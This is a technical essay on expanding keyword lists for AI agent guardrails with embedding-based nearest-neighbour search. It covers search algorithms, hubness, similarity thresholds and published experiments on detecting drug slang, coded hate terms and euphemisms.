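The search does not require the reference terms to come from other guardrails. A company could use a general vocabulary, terms from its own documents or a thesaurus. The application also mentions a thesaurus as an alternative to embeddings.

| Reference set | What it offers | What it probably lacks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents' guardrail elements | Terms that somebody wanted to filter, including slang and phrases | Terms that nobody has listed | A poor entry spreads to many agents |
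| General vocabulary | Most words in public use | Code names, new slang and many phrases | Many harmless candidates |
| Company documents | Internal jargon and code names | Words that employees use only in conversation | Everyday business terms |
| Thesaurus | Established synonyms, often grouped by sense | Slang, code names and misspellings | Synonyms for the wrong sense |

A general vocabulary could supply "redundancy" even if no agent's guardrails listed it, but it would also contain opposites with similar embeddings, such as "hiring", which hardly anyone would put on a blocklist. Collecting terms from existing guardrails avoids many such unwanted matches, because a person has already judged each term worth filtering, even if for another purpose.

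Phrases are hard to cover with a general vocabulary because 100,000 words can form 10 billion two-word phrases. Whoever builds the database has to select some, such as those that occur often. That selection would probably include "hurt myself" but miss a phrase that became popular last month.

A company's own documents are the best place to find "Project Maple", but adding the name to the database is not enough with an off-the-shelf model. The application suggests training the embedding model further on company text, which could bring "Project Maple" closer to "layoff" if the text uses both in similar ways. The most useful documents would be confidential memos about the job cuts, which the company may not want to use for training.

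A thesaurus needs no embeddings. It can list "redundancy" under both "dismissal" and "surplus", so a reviewer can choose the intended sense. Different reference databases miss different terms, so it is probably better to search several and label each candidate with its source than to rely on one.

### The nearest terms and the terms within a radius

A search can return a fixed number of terms, the *k* nearest, or every term within a certain distance of the keyword. The application allows either method, or both together. Suppose "layoff" has these similarities to five terms in the database:

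| Term | Similarity to "layoff" |
|---|---|
| "redundancy" | 0.84 |
| "downsizing" | 0.82 |
| "severance" | 0.71 |
| "hiring" | 0.69 |
| "laptop" | 0.22 |

A search for the two nearest terms returns "redundancy" and "downsizing". A search for the five nearest also returns "laptop", because it has to return five terms even if some are irrelevant. A search for all terms with a similarity of at least 0.8 returns "redundancy" and "downsizing". It would return nothing for a keyword with no close neighbours, but it would return 300 terms if that many met the threshold.

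For embeddings of length 1, a similarity cutoff corresponds to a radius, because the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.8 therefore means a squared distance of 0.4 and a distance of about 0.63. *The Faiss library* (2024) describes a widely used collection of search programs, including a function that returns everything within a chosen radius.

For a guardrail, the radius makes more sense as the basic rule, because whether a term belongs on the list should not depend on how many other terms are nearby. A cap on the number of results is still a useful safeguard, but the software should warn the reviewer whenever the cap cuts off the list.

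### Exact search

The simplest search compares the keyword with every term in the database. If all embeddings have length 1, each cosine similarity is a dot product, which takes one multiplication for each number in the embedding. For 100,000 terms with 384 numbers each, one search needs 38.4 million multiplications and almost as many additions. At four bytes per number, the embeddings take about 154 megabytes of memory.

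That is little work for a modern computer. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) reports that an exact search through 1.2 million word embeddings, with 100 numbers each, took 95 milliseconds on a single processor thread. That search needed 120 million multiplications. If time scales with the number of multiplications, a search through the 100,000 terms would take about 30 milliseconds on the same machine, and searches for fifty keywords would take about 1.5 seconds.

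Search time grows with the number of terms. For the 15 million Turkish terms that Tosun and colleagues searched, with 384 numbers each, the same calculation gives four to five seconds per keyword. The application describes possible platforms with up to trillions of guardrail elements. An exact search through one trillion would take about three and a half days.

Such a database would consist almost entirely of duplicates, though. If a million agents list "suicide", they all need the same embedding, and the database can store it once. Blocklists contain far fewer distinct words and phrases than total entries, so the size of the platform is not in itself a reason to give up exact search.

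The application also lists k-dimensional trees and similar structures, which divide up the space so that an exact search can skip parts of it. These are unlikely to help, because text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions and, as Malkov and Yashunin point out, exact methods of this kind are much faster only when there are few. A search that is much faster than a full comparison normally makes some errors.

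### Searching through a graph

Malkov and Yashunin introduced the best-known approximate method, Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW). It builds a graph that links each term to a limited number of nearby terms, and it searches by following these links.

The graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every term, and each higher layer contains a random selection of the terms below it. With the recommended settings and 16 links per new term, one term in 16 also appears in the layer above. For 100,000 terms, that leaves about 6,250 in the second layer, 390 in the third and 24 in the fourth. Links in the upper layers cover long distances because those layers contain few terms.

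The search for neighbours of a keyword has four steps:

1. It starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer.
2. It calculates the keyword's similarity to each linked term and moves to the closest, repeating this until no linked term is closer than the current one.
3. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same term until it reaches the bottom layer.
4. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best terms found so far and explores the links of the closest unexplored term. It stops when that term is further from the keyword than the worst term on a full list, and returns the *k* best.

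The length of the list in the fourth step is a setting called *ef*. A longer list makes the search slower but more thorough. Suppose the search for "layoff" reaches "contract" in the bottom layer, which has these links:

| Term | Similarity to "layoff" | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| "contract" | 0.35 | "salary", "notice" |
| "notice" | 0.50 | "contract", "dismissal" |
| "dismissal" | 0.72 | "notice", "sacking" |
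| "sacking" | 0.75 | "dismissal" |
| "salary" | 0.42 | "contract", "surplus" |
| "surplus" | 0.45 | "salary", "redundancy" |
| "redundancy" | 0.81 | "surplus" |

If the list has room for only one term, the search moves from "contract" to "notice", "dismissal" and "sacking". The next unexplored term is "salary", which is further from "layoff" than "sacking" is, so the search stops. It misses "redundancy", the closest term to "layoff", and it also does so when the list holds two or three terms. If the list holds four, "salary" stays on it long enough for the search to explore that term, then reach "surplus" and finally "redundancy".

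HNSW makes such dead ends less common through the way it links new terms. When it adds a term, it considers candidates from nearest to farthest and skips any that is closer to a term already linked to the new one than to the new term itself. A new term at the edge of one cluster can then get a link to another cluster, even if all its closest neighbours are in its own.

The number of comparisons should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of terms, so searching a million terms should take only about twice as many comparisons as searching a thousand. Malkov and Yashunin's proof assumes ideal links, which the method only approximates. Their simulations support logarithmic growth for embeddings with few dimensions, but they acknowledge that more evidence is needed for high-dimensional data.

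HNSW's upper layers may be unnecessary for text embeddings. *Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2024) compared HNSW with a version that had only the bottom layer. The two were about equally fast and accurate on high-dimensional data, with collections of up to 100 million embeddings. Building the single-layer version used 38% to 39% less peak memory on two of the large collections.

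### Inverted files and product quantisation

An inverted file divides the embeddings into clusters and searches only those closest to the keyword. For 100,000 embeddings, *Fast-MWEM* (2026), a paper on releasing private data, uses a formula that would give about 632 clusters, with the nearest ten searched. If the clusters are similar in size, the search compares the keyword with the 632 cluster centres and then with about 1,580 terms, or 1.6% of the database. It misses any close neighbour that lies just across the boundary of an unsearched cluster.

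The number of clusters a search needs to visit depends on the kind of search. In an experiment with 65,536 clusters, *Vector search with small radiuses* (2024) found that searches for the *k* nearest embeddings kept improving as they visited more clusters. Searches for embeddings within a radius gained almost nothing after the first eight clusters under the stricter settings. This is weak evidence that keyword expansion with a high similarity threshold would also need to visit only a few clusters, although the experiment did not test keywords.

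Product quantisation saves memory by storing approximate embeddings. It cuts each embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the closest entry in a table of standard pieces. For example, an embedding with 384 numbers normally takes 1,536 bytes. Cutting it into 48 pieces, with 256 standard pieces to choose from for each, reduces this to 48 bytes. In Malkov and Yashunin's comparison on 200 million image embeddings, HNSW used 64 gigabytes of memory, while two systems based on product quantisation used 30 and 23.5.

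Similarities calculated from the approximate embeddings are also approximate, so a term with a true similarity of 0.81 might score 0.79 and fall below a threshold of 0.8. A common remedy is to collect more candidates than necessary and recalculate their similarities with the original embeddings. This corrects the order of the candidates but cannot recover a term that was not among them.

### How a missed neighbour becomes a false negative

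The recall of an approximate search is the share of the true *k* nearest neighbours that it finds. This is different from the recall of the guardrail, which is the share of forbidden messages that it catches. If a search with 95% recall returns 20 terms for each of 50 keywords, it misses an average of 50 of the 1,000 true neighbours.

If "redundancy" is missing from the reference database, the software creates no rule for it, and the reviewer does not see it among the candidates. Messages about redundancies then go through unnoticed. The results don't look incomplete, because the search still returns 20 terms by including the next nearest one.

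Missing a keyword does more damage than missing a document in a document search, because the error affects every message, rather than a single query, until someone notices it or a later expansion finds the keyword. Repeating the search with the same graph and settings will miss "redundancy" again, because HNSW starts from the same entry point and follows the same links.

Approximate search is therefore hard to justify for most keyword lists. Lin (2024), in *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, considers exact search viable for document collections too, particularly smaller ones. Speed matters even less for keyword expansion, since the software can expand a list overnight and store the result. At the speed calculated above, searching even 15 million terms for 50 keywords would take less than four minutes.

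The base keywords do not depend on the user's message, so even when expansion happens during a session, the software can run the exact search once for each keyword, save the results, and repeat the search only when the database changes. If the database is too large for this, a company can run exact searches on a random sample of keywords and compare the results with those of the approximate search, to estimate how many neighbours are missing and see whether a larger *ef* would help.

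### Hubs and antihubs

Even an exact search may return the same few terms, called hubs, for many different keywords. One measure of this problem is N_k(*x*), the number of terms in the database that have *x* among their *k* nearest neighbours. The average of N_k(*x*) across the database is *k*, because each term has *k* nearest neighbours. In a database with hubs, a few terms have very high counts and many have counts close to zero.

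*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) uses a score that summarises how unequal the counts are:

H = Σₓ |N_k(x) − k| / (2k(m − 1))

Here *m* is the number of terms. Suppose there are five terms and each has one nearest neighbour, with counts of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The absolute differences from the average of 1 add up to 4, and dividing by 2 × 1 × 4 gives a score of 0.5. If every term had a count of 1, the score would be 0.

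The two terms with a count of 0 are antihubs. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a paper on software for measuring and reducing the problem, defines antihubs as objects that never appear among the neighbours of others. A hub such as "situation" might make a guardrail block many ordinary messages, but a reviewer can see it and remove it. An antihub is harder to notice because a search for the *k* nearest terms may leave it out for every keyword on the list. Searching within a radius partly avoids this because it includes every term above the similarity threshold, even if many others are closer.

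Hubs tend to be terms near the average of all embeddings. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains that, under ordinary distance, points near the average are close to many other points, and that this effect grows with the number of dimensions. Something similar happens with cosine similarity. If all embeddings have length 1, a term's average similarity to the whole database is the dot product of its embedding with the average embedding. For example, the embeddings (1,0), (0.8,0.6), (0.6,0.8) and (0,1) have an average of (0.6,0.6). The middle two have an average similarity of 0.84 to the whole set, counting themselves, and the outer two have 0.6. If the average embedding were zero, all terms would have the same average similarity.

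It is unclear how serious hubness is in a database of keywords. Munyampirwa and colleagues counted how often searches visited each point in a graph. With ordinary distance, the visits became concentrated on fewer points as dimensions increased. With cosine distance, they found no dramatic concentration, even for embeddings with 1,024 or 1,536 dimensions. They suggest that hubs help graph searches by providing fast routes between distant regions, which would explain why HNSW does not need its upper layers. But searches do not necessarily return the points they often pass through, so the result does not rule out hubs among the expansion terms. Anyone with a database of 100,000 terms can calculate N_k directly and look at the terms with the highest counts.

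If there are hubs, several methods can reduce their influence. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven, including cross-domain similarity local scaling. This method doubles the similarity of two terms and subtracts each term's average similarity to its own nearest neighbours. Suppose "situation" has a similarity of 0.78 to "layoff" and an average of 0.80 to its own neighbours, while "redundancy" has 0.74 and 0.60. If the average for "layoff" is 0.70, the adjusted scores are:

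- "situation": 2 × 0.78 − 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.06
- "redundancy": 2 × 0.74 − 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.18

"Redundancy" now ranks above "situation". The adjusted scores are on a different scale from cosine similarities, so the company needs a new threshold to replace 0.8.

### Changing the embedding model

A company may want to change its embedding model because another handles single words better or covers more recent slang. Word2vec and GloVe, which the application lists as suitable, have no embedding for a word that did not occur in their training text, so the database cannot store "unalive" if that text did not include it.

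The new model requires new embeddings for every term in the database, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. Suppose the old model gives "layoff" the embedding (1,0) and "redundancy" (0.8,0.6), while the new one gives them (0,1) and (−0.6,0.8). The similarity is 0.8 in both models, since the new embeddings are the old ones rotated by 90 degrees. But comparing "layoff" from the old model with "redundancy" from the new one gives a similarity of −0.6. If both models produce embeddings of the same length, the software will run this comparison without an error, and the search will return unrelated terms or none.

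The database therefore has to keep the original text of each term along with its embedding. Embedding 100,000 short terms again is a small job, but the company also has to rebuild any search graph or clusters, choose a new similarity threshold, expand all its keywords again and review the changes.

Further training of an existing model has the same effect, because it changes the embeddings. If each organisation on a platform trains the model on its own documents, as the application suggests, each needs its own version of the whole database. They can still share terms as text, but not embeddings.

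## Whether nearest-neighbour search finds the right terms

An exact search always returns the terms closest to a keyword, but a person has to judge whether they belong on the list. Researchers who study drug slang, hate speech and search engines were expanding word lists with embeddings years before the 2026 application proposed it for AI agents, and several checked the results. Most used word2vec or related models, so current models might do better on the same tasks. But some of the errors come from how people use words, and these will occur with newer models too.

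### Slang for marijuana

The experiment closest to keyword expansion is in *Detecting Novel and Emerging Drug Terms Using Natural Language Processing*, where Simpson, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for drug slang that official lists did not yet include. They trained a word2vec model on 82.6 million US tweets from July 2016, treating common two-word phrases as single terms, and got embeddings for 662,742 terms. They then took the 200 terms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.46 to "ganja". Two researchers classified each term using official drug lists, Urban Dictionary and drug forums, and a third decided the 22% on which they disagreed.

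Only 65 of the 200 candidates were names for marijuana. Another 50 were related words such as "blunts" and "bong rips", 57 were about other drugs, and 28 had no clear connection to drugs. How good this is depends on the rule:

| What the rule is against | Correct candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Names for marijuana | 65 | 32.5% |
| Anything to do with marijuana | 115 | 57.5% |
| Anything to do with drugs | 172 | 86% |

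Thirty of the names the search found were missing from lists that drug researchers in Denver, Chicago and Philadelphia had written for the project. One was "jazz cabbage", which seems to have come into use only a few months earlier, and another was a pair of leaf emojis. The experts surely knew some of the thirty, such as "reefer", but had not thought of them, like the students in the experiment by King and colleagues.

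A correct candidate can still be a bad keyword. The 65 names include "broccoli", "oregano" and "grape juice", and a filter that blocked those terms would mostly block harmless questions about food.

The choice of seed also mattered. Simpson and colleagues tried "weed" as well as "ganja". At the best cutoff for each seed, "ganja" retrieved 55% of the experts' terms (counting spelling variants) and "weed" retrieved 45%. Averaging the two embeddings gave 49%, which was worse than using "ganja" alone. The researchers did not try "marijuana", which is probably what a compliance officer would type.

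### Words with an ordinary meaning

Excluding spelling variants, 32 of the experts' terms occurred in the tweets, and the search returned 15 of them, a recall of 47%. The researchers had picked the cutoff using the same list, so recall on a different list might be lower.

To find out what distinguished the 17 missing terms, the researchers read up to 200 tweets containing each term and estimated how often it referred to marijuana. The search had returned every term that referred to marijuana in at least 21.8% of its tweets, and none that did so less often. "Kush" meant the drug in 89% of tweets, "bud" in 10% and "green" in 1%.

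A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose a word's embedding is the average of its senses, weighted by how often people use each one. Let the drug sense be (1,0), the ordinary sense (0,1), and *p* the share of uses that refer to the drug. The word's embedding is then (*p*, 1 − *p*), and its similarity to the drug sense is

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.99, and for *p* = 0.1 it is 0.11. To reach 0.46, a word would have to refer to the drug 34% of the time. The actual percentage was lower, presumably because the two senses of a word are seldom at right angles. "Bud", for example, scored 0.36, much more than the model predicts. The boundary is also less sharp than it looks. "Wax" referred to marijuana in 21.3% of tweets and "flame" in only 1.3%, yet "wax" just missed the cutoff with a score of 0.45 and "flame" scored 0.40.

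These misses do little harm if the guardrail is a plain word list. If a filter blocked "green", about 99 in 100 of the tweets it stopped would have nothing to do with marijuana, so it is right to leave the word out even though this counts against recall. The misses matter more if the guardrail uses context markers, which are meant for ambiguous words like these. If the search never proposes "bud", the guardrail will have no rule for that word that a marker could limit to talk of drugs.

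### The text the model learned from

Whether a slang term is close to a keyword depends on the contexts in which the term appeared in the model's training data. Researchers ran two experiments to find coded hate terms, which people use to avoid filters.

*Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (Taylor, Peignon and Chen, 2017) gives the example of "skypes", a coded term for Jews. In a model trained on fairly clean tweets, its four closest neighbours were messaging services such as WhatsApp and Snapchat. In a model trained with the same method on text from a white supremacist community, they included "cockroaches" and "animals". Nearest-neighbour search could have linked "skypes" to a hate-speech list only in the second model.

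Taylor and colleagues started from a published list of hate terms, followed chains of nearest neighbours in embeddings of the extremist text, and kept words that were more common in that text than in ordinary tweets. This produced 55 words closely linked to hate speech and 262 loosely linked ones. The researchers picked eight of the words by hand, added two controls, and had around 50 people rate sentences containing them. The raters usually recognised the hateful uses without knowing what the words stood for. This is good evidence that context reveals when a coded word is being used hatefully, but how many words on the list were correct is unknown.

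Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, took nearly the opposite approach. They used 850 hateful tweets containing the code word "skypes" and a word2vec model trained on news. In news text, a code word such as "google" has little in common with the words that usually surround it in a hateful tweet, so they looked for words that were unusually far from the words they appeared with. After they removed negative, very general and very specific words, partly by hand, the method produced a cluster of ten words. Six of these made up five of the ten other code words then in circulation, since "car salesman" counts as two words. Of the five code words it missed, three had no embedding in the news model.

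Nearest-neighbour expansion will miss a coded word if the model has learned only its ordinary meaning, because the word's embedding will be far from the keyword's. Magu and Luo could find such words only because they were out of place.

Query expansion in search engines is a larger test of the same idea. It adds related words to a search, so that a person who types "gasoline tax" also gets documents that use other terms. *Query Expansion with Locally-Trained Word Embeddings* (Diaz, Mitra and Craswell, 2016) compares embeddings trained on large general collections with "local" ones. Each local model is word2vec trained on 1,000 documents sampled from the original query's results, with preference given to the best matches. The general model's neighbours for "cut" included "squeeze", "reduce" and "slash", while the neighbours for the same word in the local "gasoline tax" model included "tax",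 "deficit" and "budget".

They tested both kinds on 600 queries in three collections. The score below rates the first ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top.

| Collection | No expansion | Best general embeddings | Best local embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (150 queries) | 0.514 | 0.545 | 0.563 |
| News (250 queries) | 0.467 | 0.472 | 0.517 |
| Web pages (200 queries) | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.258 |

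General embeddings improved the score by 1% to 7% and local ones by 10% to 19%. Both ranges come from the best of several models of each kind, so they overstate the typical gain. When Diaz and colleagues looked beyond the first ten results, the advantage of general embeddings over no expansion mostly disappeared, while local embeddings stayed ahead almost everywhere.

A guardrail would not gain as much, because a search engine is far more tolerant of bad terms. It mixes the expansion terms with the original query:

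new weight = λ × original weight + (1 − λ) × expansion weight

If λ is 0.8 and there are ten equally weighted expansion terms, each gets 2% of the total weight, so one irrelevant term barely changes the ranking. In a keyword filter, one such term can block a message by itself. The local neighbours of "cut" also included "house", "bill" and "plan", which may help find articles on tax policy but would make no sense on a blocklist.

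Still, the experiment supports the application's suggestion to train the embedding model on a company's own text. Getting enough text is difficult. An assistant that receives 1,000 messages a day would need about 226 years to collect as many messages as Simpson and colleagues had tweets. Even with that many, they found that Twitter users wrote too little about heroin and methamphetamine for the method to look promising. The local models of Diaz and colleagues show that a small collection can be enough if it is about the right topic. A company could similarly train a model on the documents that best match its base keywords, though these will under-represent people who avoid the keywords altogether.

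The source of the text matters as well as the amount. *The Use of Natural Language Processing Methods in Reddit*, a scoping review, reports that Adams and colleagues found Reddit a better source of opioid synonyms for a keyword filter than Twitter.

### Looking at sentences as well as words

A word2vec-style search gives "pot" one embedding, in which saucepans and flowerpots compete with marijuana. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, avoided this by asking which words could replace a keyword in a particular sentence. Their method works as follows:

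1. It collects every sentence that contains a listed keyword, such as "marijuana", and blanks the keyword out.
2. The language model BERT, which the researchers had trained further on posts from the same forums, estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the blank.
3. The method discards a sentence if no listed keyword is among the five likeliest words. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" is too vague to be useful, since the answer might be "jobs".
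4. For each candidate word, it adds up the probabilities from the remaining sentences and ranks the words by their totals.

Suppose two sentences remain. In the first, "weed" has a probability of 0.30 and "pot" 0.20. In the second, "weed" has 0.25, "pot" 0.10 and "gold" 0.20. The totals are 0.55 for "weed", 0.30 for "pot" and 0.20 for "gold". Most sentences with "pot" are about cooking, but they no longer affect its total because the method uses only sentences about drugs.

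Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1.3 million Reddit posts about drugs and online drug markets, 311,000 posts about weapons and 2.9 million posts from the social network Gab, in which they looked for sexual terms. The seeds were 33 drug names, nine weapon terms and 12 sexual terms. For comparison, they ranked words by average word2vec similarity to all the seeds, and also reran the two hate-speech methods. Each cell gives the share of correct terms among the first 10 candidates and then among the first 100:

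| Method | Drugs | Weapons | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours with word2vec | 10%, 9% | 30%, 18% | 10%, 9% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 20%, 11% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 3% |
| Magu and Luo | 30%, 19% | 30%, 4% | 20%, 11% |
| Filling in the blank | 50%, 36% | 40%, 20% | 70%, 19% |

Filling in the blank was clearly better, but most of its first 100 candidates were still wrong. It did much worse in a preliminary test on racial slurs, apparently because people in that collection used slurs interchangeably with general swearwords.

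The true figures are probably somewhat higher for every method, because for this table the researchers counted a term as correct only if it was on an existing list, such as the US Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) list of drug slang. When they looked at ten of their own method's highest-ranked "errors" for drugs, they considered only five to be real errors. Similarly, in the marijuana experiment, the precision of the 200 candidates rose from 14% against the experts' list to 32.5% once people had looked up each term. The researchers also could not use the DEA list to measure what the methods missed, because many of its terms never occurred in the posts, or occurred only in their ordinary sense.

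Another way to improve on nearest-neighbour search is to use examples of words that do not belong on the keyword list. In *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018) had five people judge whether each of 1,650 negative words, such as "idiot" and "disappointed", was abusive. For 551 of the words, at least four of the five said yes. The researchers trained a classifier on both the abusive words and the rest. With only embeddings as input, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 75.7 out of 100. The score rose to 81.6 when the classifier also used information such as dictionary definitions and how often a noun appears in phrases like "called me a ...".

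They used the better classifier to pick 2,989 abusive words from the negative words in Wiktionary, and built a second list of the same size from embeddings alone. They evaluated the lists by using them to identify abusive posts, rather than by checking each word. Each time, they trained on one of four collections and tested on another. Averaged over all 12 combinations, the original 551 words scored 58, the embedding-only expansion about 63 and the classifier's expansion 67.

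Much of the apparent benefit of the embedding-only list comes from three tests in which the classifier using the original list did no better than always guessing the more common answer. Without those tests, expanding the list with embeddings alone hardly helps, raising the average from 63 to about 64, while the fuller method raises it to 68.

A guardrail administrator could copy this approach with little effort. The application's expansion database could store each candidate that a reviewer rejects as an example of a word that doesn't belong. After a few hundred decisions, a company would have enough data to train a classifier that reflects its own rules.

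### Why "unalive" is hard

A new word is a problem for any embedding model trained before people began to use it. The word may be missing from the model, as the three code words were from the news model. Most newer models split unfamiliar words into pieces, so they can place a new word, but only by its spelling.

"Unalive" was a rare adjective meaning "lifeless" before social media users made it a verb. Take a model that has never seen the verb and builds the word from "un" and "alive", and suppose it has these embeddings, with only two numbers each:

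- "alive": (1,0)
- "un": (0,1)
- "suicide": (−0.6,0.8)

Adding the two pieces gives (1,1) for "unalive". Its cosine similarity is 0.71 to "alive" and 0.14 to "suicide". Expanding "suicide" with a threshold of 0.8 therefore misses "unalive", even if the reference database already contains it. Expanding "alive" would come much closer but still miss it at that threshold.

Now suppose the company trains the model further on recent posts such as "I want to unalive myself". "Unalive" appears where "kill" would, and its embedding might move to (−0.4,0.9). Its similarity to "suicide" is then 0.97, and the search finds it immediately. (Real models combine the pieces in more complicated ways, and fastText, which Taylor and colleagues used, builds words from overlapping sequences of letters, but the difficulty is the same.)

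The application's example, in which "self-harm" retrieves "unalive", therefore works only if the embedding model has learned the new meaning of "unalive". Models trained on recent web text probably have, since the word is now common, but that will not help the search find whatever term replaces it.

An existing word with a new meaning is even harder to find, because the model has already been trained on many examples of the old one. Years of ordinary use still affect the results after an update, and the marijuana experiment suggests that the search can miss a word until roughly a fifth of its uses are new. Training a separate model on only the latest month gives recent uses more weight. Simpson and colleagues detected "jazz cabbage" so early this way, although their model still excluded terms that occurred fewer than ten times.

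Filling in the blank would not solve this either, because the method of Zhu and colleagues can suggest only words in BERT's vocabulary, which was fixed before training. It can identify "ice" as a term for methamphetamine, but it cannot suggest a word that BERT splits into pieces.

An easier fix is to store a short definition with each term and embed both together. An old model can place "Unalive: slang for killing or dying by suicide" correctly because the definition uses familiar words. In the experiment by Wiegand and colleagues, definitions from the dictionary WordNet were the most useful single source of linguistic information about whether a word was abusive. Somebody has to write the definition first, so this method can't discover new words, but it helps to share them among many agents.

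### Terms in other languages

An employee in Munich may ask the assistant about "Stellenabbau", the German word for job cuts. Many current embedding models cover several languages and place translations close together, so a search for "layoff" might find the German term directly. Another option is to translate the base keywords first and expand each one in its own language.

Both approaches need care with words that have more than one meaning. "Entlassung" can mean a dismissal from a job or a patient's discharge from hospital. German also forms compound words, so a filter that looks for the exact word misses "Entlassungswelle", a wave of layoffs. Substring matching catches it, but also catches "Entlassungsbrief", a hospital discharge letter.

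In a list that combines languages, a harmful term from one language can also match a harmless word in another. "Gift" is the German word for poison. If the expansion of "poison" adds it to a filter for all messages, the filter will block English speakers who want help choosing a leaving gift for a colleague. Each term therefore needs a context marker for its language, and the filter has to identify the language of a message before checking it against the list, which is difficult for short or mixed-language messages.

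Expansion quality probably varies a lot between languages, because the available training text does. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) expanded keyword lists to retrieve documents in English and German. Its ready-made English embeddings were trained on a huge web crawl, while those for German tweets were trained on the German Wikipedia, which contains little of the slang used on Twitter. Some of the terms that best identified relevant documents had no ready-made embedding. The paper also trained embeddings on each document collection, which gives a term an embedding if it occurs there often enough.

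English-speaking reviewers cannot judge most of these candidates, so a multinational company needs reviewers for each language. Without them, it would be safer for the guardrail to flag messages containing foreign-language expansion terms than to block them.

### Asking a language model

A company could skip the search and ask a language model for terms related to "layoff". The main advantage is that a prompt can include the rule, while an embedding search receives only the keyword. The company can specify that the assistant must not discuss upcoming job cuts, that questions about competitors are fine, and that the list should leave out opposites and everyday business words. The model can also suggest phrases that nobody has stored in a database, such as "letting people go".

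The less obvious disadvantages are that the model may return a different list each time, and that the terms come without similarity scores to show how close they are. The model may also refuse to write out slurs or drug slang. If it relies only on its training data, it also has the "unalive" problem, because that data doesn't include words that appeared later.

Giving the model recent text to read solves the last problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did something similar on a large scale, but used its list to filter training data rather than to guard an agent. The aim was to train new language models with little knowledge of biological weapons. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military or terrorist uses, and a further prompt refined the list. The filter then flagged every training document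 that contained at least two of the terms.

The list flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller set that had more scientific text and was used for the final stage of training. The weakness of this method is that a model that extracts typical words from dangerous documents will also extract words typical of harmless documents on the same subject, such as "pathogen", which was on the list.

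O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a smaller language model on about 198,000 labelled documents to review those the keywords had flagged. In the final-stage set, this lowered the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%, releasing nearly half of those flagged. The released fraction only approximates the keywords' false positive rate, because the reviewing model also makes mistakes and the researchers deliberately set both filters to remove too much rather than too little. Still, the result suggests that a list written by a language model needs a second check as much as one from an embedding search.

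An agent's guardrail can use the second check, but the two-term requirement is harder to apply. A long scientific article that is really about weapons almost always contains several listed terms, whereas a chat message of a dozen words often contains only one. A guardrail that required two terms would let through "Are there going to be redundancies?"

The two methods can also be used together. An embedding search can quickly return the nearest few hundred terms, and a language model, given the rule, can then remove terms like "hiring", "laptop" and "broccoli" before a person sees the list.

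## Setting the similarity threshold

A search within a radius needs a value for the radius. For a base keyword *b* and a reference database *R*, the expansion set at a similarity threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) is

E(b, τ) = {x in R : cos(b, x) ≥ τ}

The expanded list contains every term in the database whose similarity to the keyword is at least the threshold τ. Lowering τ can only add terms, so the filter catches more of the messages it should block and more that it shouldn't. The size of each increase depends on how often people use the added terms and what they mean by them, which similarity scores don't measure.

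### Eight terms near "money laundering"

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to refuse help with money laundering, and a search for terms near "money laundering" returns eight candidates. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Term | Similarity | Harmless messages a day | Harmful messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| "laundering cash" | 0.91 | 2 | 10 |
| "anti-money laundering" | 0.88 | 300 | 0 |
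| "clean dirty money" | 0.79 | 1 | 8 |
| "tax evasion" | 0.72 | 60 | 0 |
| "smurfing" | 0.64 | 3 | 6 |
| "structuring" | 0.58 | 150 | 5 |
| "shell company" | 0.55 | 80 | 0 |
| "bank transfer" | 0.47 | 5,000 | 0 |

"Smurfing" and "structuring" both mean splitting a large sum into deposits small enough to escape a bank's reporting rules, but customers also ask about structuring a loan. Assume that each message contains only one of these terms and that none contains the base keyword. (The filter splits messages at spaces, so "anti-money" counts as one word and "anti-money laundering" does not match "money laundering".) The results at five thresholds are:

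| τ | Harmful messages caught, out of 29 | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10 | 302 | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 18 | 303 | 5.6% |
| 0.60 | 24 | 366 | 6.2% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 596 | 4.6% |
| 0.45 | 29 | 5,596 | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 catches eight more harmful messages and blocks only one more harmless one, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 blocks 5,000 more people without catching any more harmful messages. One common term can cause most of the wrongful blocks. "Bank transfer" does so at 0.45, and "anti-money laundering" causes 300 of the 303 at 0.75.

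The share of correct terms on the list can therefore be a misleading measure of how well it filters messages. At a threshold of 0.75, two of the three added terms are correct, but 94% of the messages blocked by the three terms are harmless. The experiments on drug slang and hate speech mostly counted terms, so a list that did well in them could still be unusable as a filter.

In this example, no threshold can remove "anti-money laundering" and keep "clean dirty money", "smurfing" and "structuring", because it scores higher than all three. At 0.90 the filter blocks two harmless messages but catches only ten harmful ones. An administrator who sets the threshold at 0.60 and deletes "anti-money laundering" by hand catches 24 harmful messages and blocks 66 harmless ones.

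### Weighing misses against wrongful blocks

To choose a threshold, the bank has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. If one missed message is as bad as *w* wrongful blocks, the total cost is

cost(τ) = w × missed + blocked

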